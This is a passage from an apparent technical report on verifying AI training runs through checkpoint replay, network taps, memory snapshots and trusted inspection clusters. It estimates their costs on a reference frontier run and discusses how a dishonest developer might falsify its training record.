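The test kernel adds more overhead than reading alone because it competes with training for the chip's processors. The figures are plausible for the reference run, where hashing 16 gigabytes at 80 to 120 gigabytes a second takes 0.14 to 0.20 seconds, or 2 to 3% of a step if none of the hashing overlaps with training. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the overhead still needs testing on realistic training. Their scheme also relies on Poseidon, a hash function that takes little computation to check inside a cryptographic proof but is slow on ordinary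 hardware, and it is unclear whether the test kernel computed it.

An inspector who replays whole segments doesn't need these hashes, because a false intermediate value that affects the result will show up in the closing checkpoint. The hashes would mainly help to trace a mismatch to a particular layer or to compare the developer's record with the network traffic.

### Taps on the network

The developer computes all the hashes described so far, so it could commit to a consistent record of a computation that its chips never performed, or run another job and leave it out of the record. A network tap gives the inspector independent evidence by copying traffic as it passes through a cable.

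Taps on a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself, Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026. He bases the estimate on chatbot traffic. A unit of 256 chips that generates 385,000 tokens a second, at 250 bytes each with packaging, sends out 0.77 gigabits a second, so about 800 units would send roughly 600 gigabits a second. Equipment to handle a hundred times that traffic would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

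Training may need even less outside traffic. The reference run's text averages 9 megabytes a second, although sending every checkpoint to another site would add 4 gigabytes a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving the cluster, while the developer stores the originals. The device also retimes the packets and rewrites some of their header fields, so that the developer can't hide messages in the timing or headers. The small delay this adds matters little on outside links. The device makes it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret job, but it doesn't directly observe the computation.

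The traffic between chips is far heavier. Cankaya calculates that the links out of a 256-chip unit can carry 204.8 terabits, or 25.6 terabytes, a second. The reference run has 64 such units, and at full capacity their combined traffic would fill Meta's 240-petabyte storage system in about two and a half minutes.

Actual traffic is lower, but storing it would still be impractical. Suppose the cluster trains 128 copies of the model, each on its own part of the batch. To add up their gradients, each copy sends about 1.6 terabytes a step, twice the size of the gradients. All the copies together send about 207 terabytes a step, or 207 million terabytes over the run. Even at $100 per terabyte, storing that for a year would cost about $21 billion, 200 times the cost of the run.

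Recording one 32-byte hash for each gigabyte of gradient traffic, instead of the traffic itself, takes 6.6 terabytes over the whole run, little more than a single checkpoint. If training is deterministic, the opening state, the batch and the settings determine the messages in a step, so the developer can discard the traffic and rerun a step when the inspector asks about it. The developer can then show that the regenerated messages match the hashes the tap recorded. Only the sampled steps need this extra computation, and the same rerun can serve as the replay.

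The regenerated messages have to match exactly. Cankaya considers exact matching speculative and suggests that taps could instead store a small sample of the traffic itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on regeneration but say that translating between messages and model values is an unsolved engineering problem. Many messages contain partial sums, their layout depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software, and the packets carry sequence numbers and checksums that change each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest fixing the layout in a modified version of that software, adding a layer that produces a standard copy for the tap, or persuading Nvidia to support a standard format.

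Hashing at full speed is difficult too. A single 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor can hash only about 10 gigabytes a second with SHA-256, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Cankaya proposes putting an optical splitter on every link between units and using an optical switch to send one randomly chosen link at a time to the hashing hardware. This would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million, or 0.2%. Tapping deeper levels of the network could raise this to 1.5%. For the reference run's 64 units, the equipment would cost $1.5 to $11.5 million. If it lasts four years, an 81-day run's share would be about $85,000 to $640,000.

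A splitter adds no delay, but it diverts 5 or 10% of the light. Cankaya warns that even a small loss could measurably increase the failure rate of the links, and a failed link can stop the whole run. Copper cables inside a rack carry no light, so a splitter cannot capture their traffic.

An inspector can detect undeclared training by counting messages, without regenerating them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a run spread over many machines exchanges data at every step. If the tap counts more exchanges than the declared number of steps would produce, the developer has trained for longer than it reported.

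### Snapshots of chip memory

Shavit's proposed memory snapshots can interrupt training, because the firmware briefly freezes a chip at random moments while it copies the weights to the host and hashes them. The timing has to be unpredictable, or the developer could load fake weights just before a snapshot. Shavit's example uses an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

Each chip would pause only about eight times in 81 days, but the reference run has 16,384 chips, so one of them would pause every 53 seconds on average. Shavit warns that the other chips may have to wait each time, so every pause could delay the whole run. If 128 chips share each copy of the model, a chip holds 6.3 gigabytes of weights and needs about a quarter of a second to copy them at 25 gigabytes a second. The roughly 133,000 pauses would then lengthen the run by 0.5%, which would cost $480,000. If the firmware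 couldn't locate the weights and copied all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory, the pauses would lengthen the run by 6%, which would cost $6 million.

Shavit recommends taking snapshots as rarely as possible while still leaving evidence on most of the chips used in a large run. For the reference run, 0.01 snapshots per chip per day might be enough. About 55% of the chips would have at least one snapshot by the end, so the inspector would have to examine nearly twice as many chips, but the cost of the shorter pauses would fall to $48,000. To check a snapshot, the inspector also has to replay an average of 100 steps from the previous checkpoint, which costs $10,000 at *R* = 1, half as much as replaying a full segment.

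## Choosing the segment length

Longer segments need fewer checkpoints but more computation to check each one. A developer that saves its training state every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 keeps a tenth as many checkpoints, but the inspector must rerun ten times as many steps for each segment they draw. If training is not exactly reproducible, the length also affects how reliable the comparison is, because rounding differences build up over a segment.

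### The cheapest length

Let *p* be the cost of keeping one terabyte for as long as the inspection requires, *S* the size of a checkpoint in terabytes, *N* the number of steps in the run and *c* the cost of a step. The developer keeps *N*/*L* checkpoints, so

storage = *pSN* / *L*

The inspector replays *k* segments of *L* steps, and each step costs *R* times what it cost the developer, so

replay = *RkcL*

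Lengthening the segments by one step saves about *pSN*/*L*² on storage and adds *Rkc* to the cost of replay. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, at

*L* = √(*pSN* / (*Rkc*))

At that length storage and replay cost the same, and together they cost 2√(*pSN* × *Rkc*).

*N*/*L* checkpoints are enough because each one ends a segment and starts the next. Su and colleagues require this, and also require the first and last checkpoints to match the declared starting model and the delivered model. SciCheck has no such rule, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest trainer could therefore commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another.

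Suppose storage costs $20 a terabyte. With 29 draws and *R* = 1, the cheapest segment length for the reference run is 198 steps. Storage and replay then cost about $573,000 each, which together is 1.15% of the run's cost. With 2,995 draws, the cheapest length falls to 19 steps and the total rises to 11.7%. The sample is 103 times larger but costs only about ten times as much, because the total grows with the square root of *k*. If the segments were still 198 steps long, the larger sample would cost about $60 million.

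A higher replay penalty also shortens the cheapest segment length. If *R* is 10, the cheapest length for 29 draws is 63 steps, and the total is $3.6 million. Keeping 198-step segments would bring the total to $6.3 million. The developer has to choose the spacing before training starts, so it needs to know roughly what hardware the inspector will have.

The choice doesn't need to be precise. Segments half or twice the cheapest length cost 25% more in total, and segments 1.5 times the cheapest length cost 8% more. Engineers use a similar square-root rule to decide how often to save checkpoints for fault recovery. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost at each failure, so the best interval is √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. In the 504-chip run that *From Detection to Recovery* describes, saves took 18 to 32 seconds and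 failures came every 56 hours on average, so the best interval was 45 to 60 minutes. During one phase the engineers saved every 81.5 minutes, and saving and lost work together took up 1.82% of the running time, compared with 1.72% at the best interval.

Since *N* × *c* is the cost of the whole run, the total can also be written as a share of that cost:

share = 2√(*Rk* × *pS* / cost of the run)

The share depends on the cost of storing one checkpoint ($113 in this example) relative to the cost of the run. It does not depend separately on the number of steps. If the developer trained the same model on ten times as much data, the share would fall from 1.15% to 0.36%.

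The derivation assumes that the inspector needs the same number of draws, *k*, at any segment length. This is reasonable if the false steps are consecutive. If they are scattered, only the total number of steps replayed matters, so longer segments would reduce storage without adding to replay, and the cheapest choice would be the longest segment that still reproduces reliably. A fixed *k* is the safer assumption because a developer has reason to group its false steps.

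### What storage really costs

The $20 is a made-up figure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate works out to $617 per terabyte per year, so *p* depends on how long the developer keeps each checkpoint. If the inspector draws the sample on the day training ends, the average checkpoint has been stored for half of the 81 days, which costs $68 per terabyte. If the developer keeps everything for another year, the cost rises to $685 per terabyte.

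| Price and retention | Cost per terabyte | Cheapest length, 29 draws | Storage and replay, 29 draws | Cheapest length, 2,995 draws | Storage and replay, 2,995 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $20 | 198 steps | $1.1 million | 19 steps | $11.7 million |
| $617 a year, until training ends | $68 | 366 steps | $2.1 million | 36 steps | $21.6 million |
| $617 a year, for one more year | $685 | 1,158 steps | $6.7 million | 114 steps | $68.2 million |

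All these figures assume *R* = 1. The 200-step segments in the earlier examples suit cheap storage or an early draw. If the developer keeps the whole record for another year, 200-step segments with 29 draws cost $20 million, which is three times the minimum cost. A large developer that pays $100 per terabyte per year would pay about $11 per terabyte for storage until the end of training, so $20 is a reasonable guess for a prompt inspection.

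Drawing segments daily lowers the cost much further. If the developer keeps each day's checkpoints for one day, a terabyte costs $1.69 to store, and the cheapest segment length for 29 draws is about 57 steps. Storage and replay then cost about $330,000, plus a small amount for keeping the drawn segments until the inspector has replayed them. With these shorter segments, the storage system would have to accept 14 gigabytes a second on average, which would still put little strain on it.

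### How rounding differences grow

If training is deterministic, a 1,000-step segment is as easy to compare with the record as a 10-step one, as the cost formula assumes. Otherwise, the replay drifts from the record, so longer segments are harder to compare.

Jia and colleagues describe the drift by adding a noise term to the training rule:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η ∇*L*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ₋₁

Here *L* is the average error over the batch and *z* is the noise from hardware and software. The uncertainty about the path, measured as entropy, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of paths that training could have taken grows roughly exponentially. Starting each replay from a recorded checkpoint removes the noise from earlier segments, so only the noise within the segment matters.

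They measured this in 2021 on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed the reproduction error as a share of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights:

- Replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001.
- Replaying the whole run from its first step gave 0.955, so the result was almost as far from the record as an unrelated model.
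- Replaying the whole run with PyTorch's deterministic operations gave 0.569.

Saving a checkpoint about every 390 steps gave a lower error than deterministic operations did over the whole run. Those operations also slowed training considerably and reduced the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. On ResNet-50, a larger classifier, they didn't reduce the error at all, probably because the noise came from parts of the program that they didn't cover. In tests with 12-step segments, the learning rate, which scales the updates, had a significant effect on the error only when it was as high as 1, where training is unstable.

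These results are too old to show what deterministic training can do now. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning, replayed 2,100 steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them matched bit for bit. The older measurements still show why an inspector who can't get exact matches shouldn't use very long segments.

### Setting the tolerance

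Jia and colleagues require the tolerance to be larger than the largest reproduction error in an honest run and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. That upper limit is far too high for a single segment. Two hundred steps are 0.02% of the reference run and may move the weights only a little, so a developer could skip the whole segment and still stay well below the limit. Shavit instead ties the tolerance to the amount of noise and the number of steps in the segment.

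Nguyen and colleagues use a better scale, which compares the error with how far the weights moved:

error = distance from replayed end to recorded end / distance from start to replayed end

If the developer did no training and recorded the starting weights again, the error is 1, whatever the segment length. The inspector replays some of their own honest segments and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error they find. The factor of ten protects honest developers from false alarms, but if the hardware is noisy, the tolerance becomes so high that a lot of cheating can go undetected.

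In the partly fabricated segment that passed SciCheck's tolerance of 0.65, the cheat had skipped 15 of 50 steps and the error was 0.58. That is higher than the 15/50, or 0.30, expected if the weights had moved in a straight line at a steady pace, because successive updates point in different directions and partly cancel out. If the directions were random, the distance covered would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would be √(15/50), or 0.55, close to the measured 0.58.

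In this rough model, a tolerance of *t* lets a developer skip a fraction *t*² of a segment's steps. A tolerance of 0.65 lets it skip about 40% of them, while a tolerance of 0.05 doesn't let it skip even one step in 50. The developer could do this in every segment, because each replay starts from the recorded weights and the full tolerance applies again. Drawing more segments would not help the inspector, because they would all pass. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for a similar reason: a cheat can accumulate small shifts in the model that each stay within the limit.

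Shorter segments give small, deliberate changes less time to add up, as Su and colleagues found with their attack on weight comparisons. An inspector who relies on a tolerance may therefore want shorter segments than the cost formula gives, which require more storage. At $20 a terabyte, 50-step segments bring the total for 29 draws to $2.4 million, about $1.3 million more than the minimum. At $68 a terabyte, the difference is $5.8 million.

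Deterministic training would remove the need for shorter segments and would cost perhaps $3 million on the reference run. On cost alone, it is worthwhile at the higher storage price but not at the lower one. It would also prevent the developer from hiding anything within the tolerance allowed for replay mismatches, which may matter more to an inspector than the cost.

### ReplayAudit's checkpoint intervals

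Xia and colleagues published the most direct study of segment length in November 2026. In their system, the developer hashes a record of every step but saves the training state only at fixed intervals. After the developer has committed to the whole record, the inspector draws individual steps. For each one, they load the nearest earlier checkpoint and replay up to the drawn step, comparing the result with the record at each step along the way. With a checkpoint every five steps, a draw takes three steps of replay on average. The study gives the time for a complete audit as

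time = *t*(start) + sum over draws of [*t*(restore) + *r* × *t*(step) + *t*(check)]

where *r* is the number of steps the inspector replays for a draw. On a 7-billion-parameter model, replay took about 3.6 seconds a step and loading a checkpoint took 0.1 seconds, so replay made up almost all of the time for each segment.

To choose an interval, Xia and colleagues calculated the time needed to audit ten sampled segments from a 200-step run. They based the calculation on measured step times and a measured writing speed of 365 megabytes a second, but didn't time an audit at each interval.

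| Steps between checkpoints | Time spent saving, 7B model | Time spent saving, 14B model | Steps replayed | Replay time, 7B model | Replay time, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79% | 7.55% | 10.0 | 35 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 2 | 2.39% | 3.77% | 15.6 | 54 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 5 | 0.96% | 1.51% | 27.7 | 96 seconds | 161 seconds |
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.75% | 47.2 | 163 seconds | 274 seconds |
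| 20 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 85.7 | 297 seconds | 497 seconds |

They chose five steps because they wanted saving to take less than 2% of the training time, and longer intervals made replay much slower. But five steps does not minimize the combined time for saving and replay. Training the 7B model for 200 steps takes 692 seconds. Saving every five steps adds 7 seconds, and the combined time is 102 seconds. Saving at every step adds 33 seconds, but the combined time is only 68. For the 14B model, the combined time is lowest when saving every two steps. The 2% limit keeps the developer's saving time low but makes the inspector's replay longer. This may be sensible, since the developer has to save during every run and the inspector replays only during audits.

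The limit may be unnecessary. The calculation assumes that training stops while the program writes each checkpoint, but Xia and colleagues also built a version that writes in the background. This cut the pause for each checkpoint from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5. With pauses that short, saving at every step would add about 0.2% to the 7B model's training time.

The inspector also does more work than the table shows. The calculation counts overlapping stretches once, but the program replays each draw separately. It sometimes replays the previous interval too, to check the change in loss from one step to the next. When the researchers audited every step of a 100-step run, the program replayed 395 steps and took almost 13 minutes. At that rate, ten draws require replaying about 40 steps rather than 28. An inspector could avoid much of this extra work by replaying each interval once and checking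 all the drawn steps in it together.

In a test of the whole system, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model for 100 steps with three deliberate violations: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The inspector drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and then rejected step 35, because the developer had reported no change in the weights but the replay showed one. By then the inspector had replayed 34 steps in 145 seconds, while the original training took 363 seconds. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two violations.

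ReplayAudit can also favour steps with unusual losses or update sizes. The inspector takes about 80% of the draws from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the whole run. Xia and colleagues calculated how many draws would have a 90% chance of including a false step, then timed audits of that size on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the developer had quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, the targeted audit needed 12 draws instead of the random audit's 37 and took 49% less time. With ten such steps, it took 67% less time. When the developer had skipped five updates, those steps did not look unusual, and the targeted audit took 38% more time than the random one.

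These savings are hard to rely on. The researchers set the number of draws knowing where the false steps were, which a real inspector wouldn't know. The developer also writes the figures that guide the draws. When Xia and colleagues replaced the unusual values with smooth ones in a 200-step run, targeted sampling needed 92 draws and random sampling only 74.

### From fine-tuning to pre-training

The 0.96% figure for saving every five steps may not hold for pre-training. It covers only the writing of checkpoints and leaves out the deterministic operations that exact replay requires, which slowed the 7B model by 13 to 50%. The checkpoints were also small because the researchers used LoRA. The 7B model's training state took up only 61 megabytes, while training all the weights would have required about 100 gigabytes. At 61 megabytes per checkpoint, a 200-step run that saves every five steps takes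 up 2.5 gigabytes, so the price of storage is negligible.

In ordinary pre-training, model size has little effect on the cheapest segment length. Checkpoint size and the compute per step both grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so their ratio stays the same if the batch size does. This doesn't hold for LoRA, because each step still runs the whole model but the checkpoint holds only the added weights. Per model weight, the LoRA checkpoint is about 1,700 times smaller than the reference run's, but the LoRA batches are also about 950 times smaller, which reduces the compute per step and offsets most of the difference.

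The larger difference is the length of the run. ReplayAudit calculates for ten draws from a 200-step run, or one draw for every 20 steps. An inspector who takes 29 draws from the reference run has one for every 34,500 steps. Since the cheapest segment length grows with the square root of *N*/*k*, this difference alone makes it about 40 times longer for the reference run.

Saving a checkpoint every five steps would be a poor choice for the reference run. Storing the resulting 200,000 checkpoints would cost $22.7 million even at $20 a terabyte, while replaying 29 segments would cost only $14,500. If training paused during saves and each of the run's 2,048 machines wrote its share of the checkpoint at 365 megabytes a second, every save would take nearly 8 seconds and the run would take 22% longer.

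Loading a checkpoint took about 3% as long as one step for the LoRA models, but the reference run's 5.67-terabyte checkpoint would take 142 seconds to load at 40 gigabytes a second, as long as 20 steps of the original training. With a fixed number of draws, loading time doesn't change which segment length takes the least time, but it means that very short segments save the inspector little time.

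### Regenerating finer checkpoints on demand

The developer can also store checkpoints far apart and create closer ones only on request, as Choi and colleagues suggest. *Verde* (2025) uses this method to settle disputes between contractors. The contractors compare hashes of their stored checkpoints to find the first one that differs. Both then rerun the segment ending there, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat the process until they narrow the disagreement to a single step.

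Suppose the developer and the inspector disagree about a 1,000-step segment of the reference run, and each saves ten new checkpoints per round of replay. Both rerun 1,000 steps, then 100, then 10, which costs each of them $111,000 at the developer's own rate. Neither has to store more than ten new checkpoints at a time. If the developer hashed every step during the original run, the inspector needs only one replay.

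Refinement is less powerful when there is no second result to compare with. Shavit suggests the inspector could ask the developer for extra checkpoints within a segment, each with a lower loss than the one before. The developer would recompute them in its own data centre, so the inspector would need only a small trusted cluster to check them. But over a few hundred steps late in training, the loss may fall too little to distinguish from random variation.

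A dishonest developer could also confine the false part of its record to one short piece. If it divides a 1,000-step segment into 20 pieces of 50 steps and only one is false, an inspector who replays one random piece has a 5% chance of finding it. An unusually large update may reveal the false piece. When Jia and colleagues forged a record by joining two unrelated training runs, the jump at the join was far larger than any genuine update. A forger could avoid such a jump by spreading the change over many pieces, but the inspector would then be more likely to pick a false one. A developer that trains for a few steps on forbidden data faces neither problem, because those updates may be no larger than usual.

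The developer can close this gap by committing to the finer checkpoints during training and recomputing them on request, as in the system that Jin and colleagues built. If it hashes the training state every *L* steps but keeps a full copy only every *D* steps, the total cost is

*pSN*/*D* + *kc*(*D* − *L*)/2 + *RkcL*

The middle term is the cost of the developer's reruns, each of which covers (*D* − *L*)/2 steps on average. The cheapest spacing for the stored copies is *D* = √(2*pSN*/(*kc*)), which is 280 steps with storage at $20 a terabyte and 29 draws. With a hash every ten steps and *R* = 1, storage costs $405,000, the reruns cost $392,000 and the inspector's replay costs $29,000. The total is $0.83 million, compared with $1.15 million when the developer stores every checkpoint it commits to.

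The saving is much larger when the inspector's computation is expensive. At *R* = 10, the total is $1.1 million instead of $3.6 million, because the developer runs most of the computation on its own efficient cluster. These figures exclude the inspector's time loading each checkpoint, and they hold only if no silent hardware error spoils the developer's rerun.

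## The inspector's hardware and how long replay takes

To replay segments, the inspector needs a cluster with enough memory to hold the training state and enough speed to finish while the result still matters.

### How much memory the cluster needs

The reference run's training state takes up 5.67 terabytes, which would fill 71 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The memory must also hold the gradients, which take up 1.62 terabytes if the program adds them in 32 bits, and the activations, which are the intermediate results that the forward pass leaves for the backward pass. A cluster of 128 chips has 10.24 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 23 gigabytes per chip for activations and working space after the state and gradients are stored.

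The batch size hardly affects how much memory the inspector needs. Each step of the reference run uses about 1,900 sequences of 8,192 tokens, but a small cluster can process a few sequences at a time and add their gradients to a running total.

An inspector with fewer chips can keep part of the state in the ordinary memory of the host machines. The chips need the master copy of the weights and Adam's averages, 4.86 terabytes in all, only for the update at the end of each step. With these on the hosts, the weights and gradients left on the chips fill 31 of them, so 64 chips leave ample room for activations. With 64 chips each transferring 25 gigabytes a second, moving the 4.86 terabytes to the chips and back takes about 6 seconds, compared with half an hour for the step itself.

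### How many chips the inspector needs

The original 16,384 chips take 7 seconds a step. If 128 chips of the same kind work as efficiently, they take 128 times as long, or about 15 minutes. A 200-step segment then takes 50 hours, and 29 segments in sequence take 60 days. In general, if the inspector's chips cost as much per hour as the developer's,

replay time = *R* × *k* × *L* × 7 seconds × 16,384 / number of inspector's chips

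Adding chips shortens the wait without changing the number of chip-hours. Because the segments are independent, four clusters of 128 chips can each replay different segments without a fast connection between the clusters. The table assumes *R* = 1 and a price of $12 million for 256 chips, as in Cankaya's estimates for network taps. The last column divides the purchase price by four, assuming the cluster lasts four years and inspects one such run a year.

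| Chips | One step | One 200-step segment | 29 segments | Purchase price | Hardware cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30 minutes | 4.1 days | 120 days | $3 million | $0.75 million |
| 128 | 15 minutes | 50 hours | 60 days | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| 512 | 3.7 minutes | 12 hours | 15 days | $24 million | $6 million |
| 4,096 | 28 seconds | 1.6 hours | 1.9 days | $192 million | $48 million |

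The replay in every row takes about 185,000 chip-hours, which would cost $580,000 at the developer's rate. With one inspection a year, the hardware cost per inspection is higher for a larger cluster because it finishes sooner and sits idle for more of the year. The 128-chip cluster is busy only a sixth of the time. If it were always busy, it could inspect 24 such runs in four years, at a hardware cost of $250,000 each.

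A 60-day wait may be too long if the developer wants to release the model as soon as training ends. Drawing and replaying segments during the run avoids most of the wait. Twenty-nine draws over 81 days average one every 67 hours, and 128 chips replay a segment in 50 hours, so the cluster can keep up with training. Some segments will still have to wait their turn when draws come close together.

The hardware could do other work when idle. Shavit points out that outside auditors could also use a trusted cluster to analyze companies' models without leaking the weights. The parties would probably want proof that nothing remained in memory between jobs. Cankaya expects that, for a group of up to a few hundred chips, provably wiping the volatile memory (which loses its contents without power) would take tens of minutes, and wiping built-in solid-state drives would take hours.

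### OPEN-1B's audit on a single device

The inspector's smaller cluster must add numbers in the same order as the original one if the results are to match bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues took this to the extreme with OPEN-1B, whose audit program replays the work of 48 chips on one device. It does the following for each step:

1. It takes the part of the batch that the first chip processed, runs the forward and backward passes on a few sequences at a time, and adds up the gradients.
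2. It does the same for the next chip and adds the result to a running total. After all eight chips of a machine, it divides the total by eight.
3. It passes each machine's average to a routine called TreeFold, which combines the averages in the same pairs as the original cluster did.
4. After the sixth machine, it divides the sum by six and updates the weights.

TreeFold works like carrying in binary addition. It holds the first machine's result until the second arrives, then adds the two. It does the same with the third and fourth, then adds the two pairs to make a block of four. If there are six machines, the fifth and sixth form another pair, which it adds to that block at the end. With eight machines, it never holds more than four partial sums, while a simple method would hold eight. It keeps only the two sums it is adding in memory and moves the rest to disk.

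The audit works only because Gensyn designed the training for it. Nvidia's standard routine adds gradients within a machine in an order that depends on how the chips are connected, so a single device could match the result to about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit. Gensyn replaced that routine with one that first moves the data between chips and then adds it in a fixed order. Processors and graphics chips can also round a division differently, so to compute averages, both the cluster and the audit program multiply by a reciprocal calculated in advance.

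Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long an audit takes, but their training speeds allow an estimate. A machine with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing, or about 5,300 per chip. At that speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.7 million tokens, plus perhaps a minute to hash the result. The original 48 chips took 28 seconds, or 22 chip-minutes. Replaying the step would use about 70% as much chip time as the original training did, because a single chip doesn't wait for a network. Near the end of training, when the batches were twice as large, replaying a step would take about half an hour.

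The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so replaying everything between two of them takes about a day on one H100. Replaying the whole run on that chip would take 2.4 years. Gensyn plans to divide the steps among many volunteers, and about 810 volunteers with one H100 each could replay the run in a day or two. This approach would be impractical for the reference run, where a single chip would take 32 hours per step and almost nine months per segment, even if it could hold the model.

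### What raises the replay penalty

With 29 segments of 200 steps, replay costs less than 1% of the reference run if *R* is below 1.7, and less than 10% if *R* is below 17. The test by Xia and colleagues suggests that *R* can be close to 1 when the inspector has the same hardware and the model fits on one chip. Their inspector took 4.3 seconds per replayed step, including loading and checks, compared with 3.6 seconds in training, so *R* was about 1.2. *R* could be higher on a frontier run for several reasons.

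**The order of additions.** Suppose the reference run trained 128 copies of the model on 128 chips each. A 128-chip replay cluster can divide the model as one copy did and process the copies' shares of the batch in turn. It then has to imitate only the sum across the copies. If the developer added the copies in pairs, as Gensyn did, TreeFold would hold at most eight partial sums, or 13 terabytes. Each of the inspector's 16 machines would hold 0.8 terabytes, which fits in a large server's ordinary memory. Moving every partial sum to and from that memory would take about two minutes of a 15-minute step, or less if the chips keep computing meanwhile. This would raise *R* to at most about 1.15.

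Adding the gradients in other orders takes more storage. In the common ring method, each slice of the gradients passes from copy to copy, and different slices start at different copies. A slice that starts at copy 100 goes through copy 128 before it reaches copy 1, so an inspector who replays the copies in order must store the first 99 contributions to that slice until copy 128 has been replayed. Averaged over all slices, the inspector must store about half of the 128 sets of gradients, or roughly 100 terabytes. The developer can avoid this by choosing an order that needs less storage before training begins.

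An inspector can use different chips from the developer's at full speed if the results only have to match within a tolerance, as Su and colleagues do. If the results must match exactly, the inspector's chips have to imitate the developer's arithmetic. Cankaya argues that this requires only a record of how the original chips ordered and rounded their sums, and has built an emulator that imitates the arithmetic for inference (running a finished model). He has not optimized it for speed, and says that the slowdown an inspector can tolerate depends mainly on how much they sample. Imitation would be unnecessary if the developer trained with arithmetic that gives identical results on different chips, such as RepOps, but this would make the developer's whole run several times slower.

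An inspector who owns the right chips avoids this penalty. Shavit suggests one trusted cluster for each type of training chip. At $6 million each, clusters for four types would cost $24 million, and the cluster for a rarely used type would be idle most of the time. Shavit also warns that compatible clusters may be hard to maintain.

**Repeated replay.** If two parties each replay every segment, *R* doubles. Some repetition is necessary anyway because the inspector's chips also make silent errors. At the rate Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate, 185,000 chip-hours of replay would include 2 to 18 errors. An inspector with one cluster would have to rerun each affected segment, at $20,000 a time, before accusing the developer. With three replays, two matching results would identify the faulty machine immediately.

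An isolated cluster has to load a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint before replaying each segment. Over a 10-gigabit link, this takes 76 minutes, which adds 2.5% to a 50-hour replay on 128 chips and 10% to a 12-hour replay on 512. A 400-gigabit link would take less than two minutes, if the hashing can keep up. Loading takes a larger share of the time when segments are short. If the developer recomputes more closely spaced checkpoints on request, so that the inspector replays only ten steps per draw, the 29 replays take three days on 128 chips. Loading over the 10-gigabit link would add another day and a half.

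### Who has to trust the cluster

Shavit's trusted cluster is the simplest arrangement, but the inspector must be sure that it computes correctly, and the developer must be sure that it leaks nothing. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The cluster reports only whether the developer passed. It has no persistent storage, so the inspector couldn't move partial sums to disk as Gensyn does.

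Several researchers doubt that rivals could agree on such a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and says work on it has to start early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the open challenges. Cankaya is more pessimistic. He says nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

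His alternative is to use separate machines that must agree. This requires at least three clusters: one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Simple glass splitters copy the signals, so each side can see everything that goes in or out. Within each cluster, a small, simple device that its owner trusts instructs ordinary AI chips and checks their results.

Three clusters of 128 chips would cost $18 million, and replaying 29 segments on all three would cost $1.74 million. At the same price per chip, the developer's 16,384 chips cost $768 million. One replay cluster would cost 0.8% of that, which is within Cankaya's stricter limit, but three would cost 2.3%, which is within only the looser one. He says the three clusters could fit in as few as three server racks, but a cluster of 16 machines with eight H100s each doesn't fit in one rack. Checking a frontier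 training run with three racks would therefore require denser hardware or a longer wait.

The clusters protect against tampering only if they don't share weaknesses, so Cankaya wants their parts to come from independent sources. But if only one of the three clusters has the developer's kind of chip, the other two have to reproduce that chip's arithmetic. With *R* = 10 for each of those two, the three replays would cost 21 times as much as one replay on the developer's kind of chip, or $12 million.

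The location of the clusters also affects the cost. Cankaya sees a security advantage in having a set in every data centre, because then data doesn't have to leave the building, even in encrypted form. But every additional site is another place where secrets could leak, and its hardware is idle whenever that site has nothing to inspect. Sharing one set among several sites would save money but require a secure way to transport the data.

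A replay server that only one side trusts would be cheaper than three clusters. If only the inspector trusts it, they know exactly which program it runs, but the developer has to let a rival's machine handle its weights and data. A server that only the developer trusts prevents leaks, but the inspector can't see which program it runs.

| Arrangement | Purchase price, 128 chips per cluster | Replaying 29 segments, *R* = 1 for each cluster | Main weakness |
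|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster that both sides trust | $6 million | $0.58 million | Rivals may never agree on the chips |
| Three clusters that check one another | $18 million | $1.74 million | Independent hardware may have to imitate the developer's chips |
| One server that only the inspector trusts | $6 million | $0.58 million | The server may leak the developer's secrets |
| One server that only the developer trusts | $6 million | $0.58 million | The server may not run the declared program |

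Physical isolation can limit leaks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how data could bypass network taps, for example through radio signals or power lines. Others cite Cankaya's estimate that shielding, filters and jamming could keep such leaks to kilobits a second for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. For the reference run's cluster, 1% of the chips' price alone is $7.7 million, which is more than a 128-chip replay cluster costs.

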